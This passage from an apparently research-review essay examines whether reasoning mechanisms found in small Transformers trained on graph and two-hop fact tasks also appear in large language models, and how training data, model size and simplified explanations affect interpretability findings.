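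| Saparov and colleagues | Edge list | The next node on a path, 883 million examples of mixed difficulty | Almost perfect up to 20 steps |
| Ye and colleagues | A list of neighbours for each node | A yes or no for every pair of nodes | Reliable up to 9 edges with two layers |

The amount of training is the most obvious difference. Altabaa and colleagues' models processed about half a million examples, counting repeats, while Saparov and colleagues' processed nearly 1,700 times as many. Each 20-node graph also gave Ye and colleagues' model 400 answers to learn from, compared with one per question in Altabaa and colleagues' experiment.

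The graph's input format also matters. A model that receives a list of neighbours doesn't have to learn which tokens belong to the same edge. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiment, the small models couldn't learn to find one edge in a list when trained only on final answers, so it isn't surprising that they couldn't learn to follow several.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, went further and built the edges into the model by allowing each node to attend only to itself and its neighbours. The model applies the same layer repeatedly, so information travels one edge per step and can't double its distance each time. After training on paths of up to 5 edges, the model was perfect on paths of up to 8 given enough steps, but no better than chance at 10. An ordinary model with a fixed number of layers was also perfect up to 5 edges but scored 77 per cent at 6.

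Extra guidance lowered accuracy here, the opposite of what Altabaa and colleagues saw. When Chen also trained a wider version of the model to give the right answer after every step, its accuracy on 10-edge paths fell from 84 per cent to about 50, which is chance. After one step, this model answered about 65 per cent of 12-edge questions correctly, even though information can't travel 12 edges in one step. It must have learned a shortcut, and Chen suggests it may have used the number of edges in the graph or at the starting node. The two results are compatible if extra labels help only when the model has enough information to predict them. Once a model has read an edge and the question, it has enough information to predict whether they match, but one step doesn't give it enough to predict whether a distant node is reachable.

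Different scoring methods can also make results look more different than they are. On Sanford and colleagues' connectivity task, one graph neural network scored 83.8 per cent with both 1,000 and 100,000 examples, which suggests that always giving the more common answer would score about the same. If so, their Transformer's 98.0 per cent would be about 88 on Altabaa and colleagues' scale, just below the pass mark.

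### What a failed experiment can show

Altabaa and colleagues' negative result is reliable for their own set-up, since they ran each experiment with five random starting points and several amounts of data. But they used one learning rate for every task and stopped after 2,048 updates, so the result doesn't show that four-layer Transformers can't learn reachability from edge lists. It is even weaker evidence that the theories identify the right obstacle.

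A better test of a proof is to vary the number of layers and see whether the point of failure moves as predicted. It did for Ye and colleagues' models, whose limit rose from 9 to 27. Merrill and Sabharwal ran a similar test without graphs, in which models had to track the combined effect of a long series of permutations. Each doubling of the length the models could handle took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

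Researchers could do the same with edge lists. They would need to find training data from which a four-layer model reliably learns reachability, and then train models with more and fewer layers on it. If the greatest distance over which the models can determine reachability doubles or triples with each added layer, they are probably merging partial paths, as in the proofs. If it grows by only one edge, they are probably following the path one step at a time, and the theorems about logarithmic depth would be a poor guide to what they learn.

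## Whether natural training data changes the mechanism

In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, small Transformers and language models failed at different tasks. The models differed in both size and training data, so the results don't show which caused the difference in failures. Critics of graph tasks mostly point to the data, arguing that a model trained on human writing develops mechanisms that no puzzle would produce.

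The best-studied test case is the two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Suppose a model has learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. These facts are the edges Russ→Hay and Hay→Showing, and the answer is at the end of a path of length two. Researchers call the middle node, Hay, the bridge. Unless stated otherwise, the models below had to answer immediately, without writing out the bridge.

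### Two facts in a small model

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer Transformer on a random graph of 2,000 made-up entities. Each entity had 20 facts linking it to other entities, for 40,000 facts in total. The training data also contained the answers to about seven two-hop questions for every fact. The researchers kept 5 per cent of the facts out of the two-hop examples, so the model learned those facts only individually.

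The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, but up to that point it had answered at most 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions correctly. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On questions that combined two set-aside facts, accuracy was still zero after two million updates.

The researchers swapped vectors between runs to work out how the trained model answers. The first five layers look up the first fact and store the bridge, and the remaining layers use the bridge to look up the second. The model therefore needs two copies of many facts, one in the lower layers for the first step and one in the upper layers for the second.

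The delay arises because memorising is quicker to learn, while the training penalty on large weights gradually favours the more compact two-step method. Memorising every answer would mean storing 40,000 facts and about 274,000 two-hop answers, whereas the two-step method needs at most 80,000 entries, two for each fact. The need for two copies also explains the failure on set-aside facts. They never served as the second step during training, so nothing in training led the model to store them in its upper layers.

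In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tested the two steps separately. The model eventually learned to use set-aside facts as the first step, but never as the second. The researchers then built a version that runs the same four layers twice, so that both steps use the same stored facts. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions in which only the second fact was set aside, and 84 per cent of those in which both were. On Wikidata facts written as sentences, it scored 79 and 66 per cent, so the fix isn't limited to symbolic data.

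The long training may matter less than the title of Wang and Yue's paper suggests. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that grokking does not guarantee that a model uses this two-step circuit, and that a model can acquire the circuit without grokking.

### New facts in language models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, facts about fictional people. Each of 693 examples linked a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer. The models were then tested on two-hop questions about the other 243. They recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and did well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they couldn't.

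In another experiment, only the first fact was invented. Llama 3 was trained, for example, on the statement that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It then had to answer questions such as who created her favourite language, which required a second fact from its earlier training. Its accuracy averaged about 20 per cent across 63 kinds of question. It had learned the second fact in only about 65 per cent of cases, so it combined the two facts correctly in roughly a third of the cases where it had learned both.

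This matches the small Transformer, which could use a set-aside fact as the first step but not as the second. Balesni and colleagues found the difference between their two experiments surprising and did not explain it, but Wang and Yue's circuit may. People write about Scala in many contexts where the reader has to know something else about it, so the model may have stored its creator during pretraining where a second step can use it. The invented birthplaces in the test questions, however, had appeared in training only as answers to direct questions.

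One of Balesni and colleagues' own results counts against the simplest version of this explanation. They trained Llama's first 12 layers on the first facts and the next 12 on the second facts, but the model still couldn't combine them, so having the facts in the right order is not enough. They suspect that the model represents the bridge in a form suited to producing the word "Hay", which may be the wrong form for looking up another fact about Hay.

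Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this idea by fine-tuning three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on facts that changed the bridge, such as a person's new country of citizenship. Shi then asked two-hop questions, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models could repeat the new facts almost perfectly but answered only about 30 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. Before the change, they had correctly answered just over half of the corresponding questions about the original facts.

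Shi then took the vector that the original model produces when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and inserted it at the bridge. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28 per cent, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55 per cent. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20 per cent. The model could already carry out the second step, but fine-tuning had not given it a usable bridge.

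This is some of the best evidence that an algorithm found in small models also occurs in language models. Both models compute the bridge and use it to find the answer, and changing the bridge changes the answer. The circuits are less alike. The small Transformer passes the bridge on at layer 5 of 8, while Qwen2.5-7B keeps reading it until about layer 24 of 28. Balesni and colleagues also cite evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has two-step circuits alongside shortcuts.

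Shortcuts make success on natural facts hard to interpret. A model might correctly name the country that hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born simply because it has seen her name near "United States". In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last entities may have appeared together in the training data. Balesni and colleagues found that appearing together in training matters even for invented facts. Llama did better than chance when they put both facts about a couple in the same training document.

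### English sentences are not enough

One of many differences between language models and Wang and Yue's Transformer is that language models learn facts from sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on English biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of them, the training data also contained two-hop statements, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend.

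After fine-tuning on two-hop questions, the best model correctly answered 76 per cent of new questions about people who had appeared in two-hop statements. For everyone else, accuracy was 1 or 2 per cent, whichever of nine kinds of extra training data the researchers used. One version of the model still failed on questions about these people even though it could recall 97 per cent of the individual facts about them. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

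The wording of the extra statements mattered. Accuracy was 2 per cent with only statements that named the friend, but statements that left the friend unnamed raised it to 54 per cent. When a statement names the friend, the model can copy the name from the text instead of working it out. Similarly, on star graphs, a model that can copy the next node learns little about planning.

Natural language therefore doesn't remove the limit that Wang, Yue and colleagues found with symbols. But these biographies came from templates. Karmim and colleagues point out that training on long natural documents might be enough for models to learn to combine facts, because such documents mention related facts together.

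### The same graph in different words

The way a graph is described in a prompt can also affect how well a language model answers questions about it. In *Talk like a Graph* (2023), Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi of Google compared several descriptions of the same graphs and found that the choice had a large effect. One description might list numbered nodes and their edges, while another might present the nodes as people and the edges as friendships.

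Those models are now several generations old, but presentation still seems to matter. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. In one test, the prompt listed the edges of a random graph with 50 to 60 nodes, each labelled with two letters. The leading models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) could name a neighbour of a given node at least 99 per cent of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. A random guess would be right about 14 per cent of the time, since typically about eight nodes are at that distance.

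In another test, the prompt contained facts from Wikidata, with invented names in place of real ones, mixed with 16 similar chains of facts. All three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 per cent of three-hop questions. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions, although they could recall each fact individually.

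The gap between the first two tests comes from more than wording. The Wikidata questions name each relation, such as "director" or "birth year", which identifies the fact to use next. In the random graph, every edge looks the same, and the model also has to check that no shorter route leads to its answer. A graph task can therefore be harder than a question about people and films even when both involve two steps.

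Detkov and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, between invented and real names. On six-hop questions, the models were right 4 to 29 per cent of the time with invented names in the prompt and 36 to 71 per cent with real ones. From memory alone they were right 2 to 6 per cent of the time, so they can't simply have been recalling whole chains. Memory may have supplied a step that they missed in the prompt, or familiar names may be easier to keep apart. Either way, replacing names with random labels to make a test cleaner may also remove something the model normally uses.

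However, the poor two-hop results in Allen-Zhu's large training runs showed that natural text doesn't teach two-step look-ups quickly. The models almost always gave a person's birth year correctly when a short prompt stated it directly, so the extra step was the problem. Using cities or colleges instead of birth years didn't help. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of two-step reasoning early in pretraining, and these can be artificial.

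Synthetic examples can also help after pretraining. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on synthetic puzzles, including ones about family relationships, improved language models' scores on multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. Some of these models had already trained extensively on synthetic reasoning problems. Many current language models have learned from both synthetic and natural data, so the contrast between the two is less sharp than it seems.

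### Induction heads and modular addition

Outside graph tasks, induction heads are the clearest case of a mechanism that carried over from small models to large ones, with copying working the same way in both. But the original two-layer model was already trained on ordinary text, so the comparison only shows that the mechanism persists in much larger models. It doesn't show whether the mechanism persists when the training data changes from artificial to natural.

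Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that some induction heads in a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, also match words by meaning, for example when a text repeats the same sentence in another language. Someone who knew only the two-layer model would have predicted the copying but probably not the matching by meaning.

With modular addition, both the data and the model size changed. Nanda's one-layer Transformer learned only sums that wrap round at a fixed limit, and it solved them by treating numbers as angles and adding the angles. But Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that later work found a variety of quite different algorithms in small models trained on this task.

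The last digit of a sum wraps round like the hours on a ten-hour clock, although the sum itself doesn't. In 36 + 59, for example, 6 and 9 add up to 15, so the last digit is 5. A language model could therefore use angles to find the last digit, but it would need some other way to find the size of the sum.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found a similar mechanism in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models represented numbers roughly along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and position along the line represents a number's size. Interventions showed that the models used this helix to add. The method of adding angles had carried over, with changes that suit ordinary numbers.

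In other studies, the mechanism looks less tidy. Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes, including one that estimates the sum and another that looks up the last digit of 6 + 9. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues describe Llama 3 and other language models as using a "bag of heuristics". Many of the important neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an answer within a certain range, and together they make the correct number more likely.

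These accounts may partly describe the same computation at different levels, since neurons that respond to ranges and last digits could together carry out an approximate rotation. But researchers have found only some parts of Nanda's algorithm in language models. One likely reason is that the small model was trained only on modular addition and had to get every sum right, while the numbers in a language model's training data are mostly small or round, so rules that cover common cases work fairly well.

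### Explanations that fail outside their data

Researchers usually check an explanation of a small model on the same kind of examples they used to develop it. Friedman and colleagues show that this can be misleading. They trained a two-layer Transformer to complete sequences of nested brackets such as `( [ ] { } )`. To close a bracket, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. They then simplified the model in ways that researchers often use to interpret models, and compared the result with the original.

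In one test, researchers reduced the vectors that control attention in the second layer from 32 numbers to 4. On bracket patterns like those in training, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. The four numbers captured coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but missed finer distinctions that the new patterns required.

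Simplifying a model can also make it look better than it is. When the researchers forced the second layer to attend to a single position, the simplified version did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Anyone using the simplified version to explain the original would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

Similar problems appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. One attention head behaved like an induction head and helped the model repeat names from earlier in the program. With a simplified version of this head, the model made the same prediction as before in 75 per cent of cases when repeating words in Java, and in as few as 61 per cent in other languages. "Copy what followed this word last time" was a fair summary of the head's role, but the simplified head didn't reproduce its behaviour.

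Explanations of graph models face the same risk. For instance, Cohen and colleagues' spectral algorithm solved 99 per cent of test graphs, but those graphs were the same kind as in training. If researchers can't extend such an explanation from 10-node graphs to 20-node ones, they have little reason to extend it to a language model.

### How training affects what researchers find

Interpretability researchers often test their tools on "model organisms", language models they have trained to show some unusual behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the training method affects how easily the tools detect the behaviour. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

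They used seven training methods, including training on example conversations, on documents that mention the quirk, and on pairs of better and worse answers. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried several tools, including activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

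The results varied widely even among models with the same quirk, and the most realistic method often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. When the researchers passed quirks on by training new models on the outputs of the first ones, activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent in models trained by the original methods. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the variation.

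More natural models aren't always harder to interpret, though. *How to train your model organism* (2026) re-examined 19 of the models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that kept more of their general knowledge. Szablewski and colleagues themselves found that mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect.

These experiments measure how easily tools find a behaviour, not whether the mechanism behind it differs, and all the models began as pretrained language models. But they show that the same tool can give very different results on two models that behave alike. A Transformer trained only on graphs is an extreme case of a model made with a single method. Researchers should test a tool on models that learned the same graph task from different kinds of data before they attribute its success to the tool itself.

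### Separating data from size

The two-hop experiments suggest that the roles in which facts appear matter more than whether they come as symbols or sentences. Both small Transformers and language models had trouble using a fact as the second step if they had learned it only in isolation. In human writing, common facts appear in many roles and often next to related facts, while many artificial datasets have neither property. The variety of the data probably matters too, since Li and Webb's small models learned different mechanisms depending on it.

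Size seems to matter less, at least in small models. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer updates but generalised in the same way. They also found that accuracy on new questions rose sooner when the training data contained more two-hop examples per fact, but not when it only contained more facts. Neither they nor Karmim and colleagues tested models close to the size of current language models. The loss of superposition during Pythia's pretraining doesn't settle whether natural data changes the mechanism, because next-token training on any kind of data could cause it.

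To separate the two effects, researchers could invent one knowledge graph and present it in three ways: as symbols, as English sentences, and as the same sentences scattered through ordinary text. They would train models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on each version. Every fact would appear equally often, and the same facts would serve as second steps in every version. Since the ordinary text would also lengthen training, a fourth version should replace it with an equal amount of unrelated artificial data.

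The researchers would then run Shi's intervention on every model that could answer the two-hop questions, replacing the bridge entity with another and checking whether the answer changes to match. If the result depended on the version of the data but not on model size, critics would be right to blame artificial data. If the result changed with model size in every version of the data, small models would be a poor guide to large ones even when trained on natural text. If only the largest models trained on natural text behaved differently, researchers would have to study data and size together, and small graph experiments could not replace that work.
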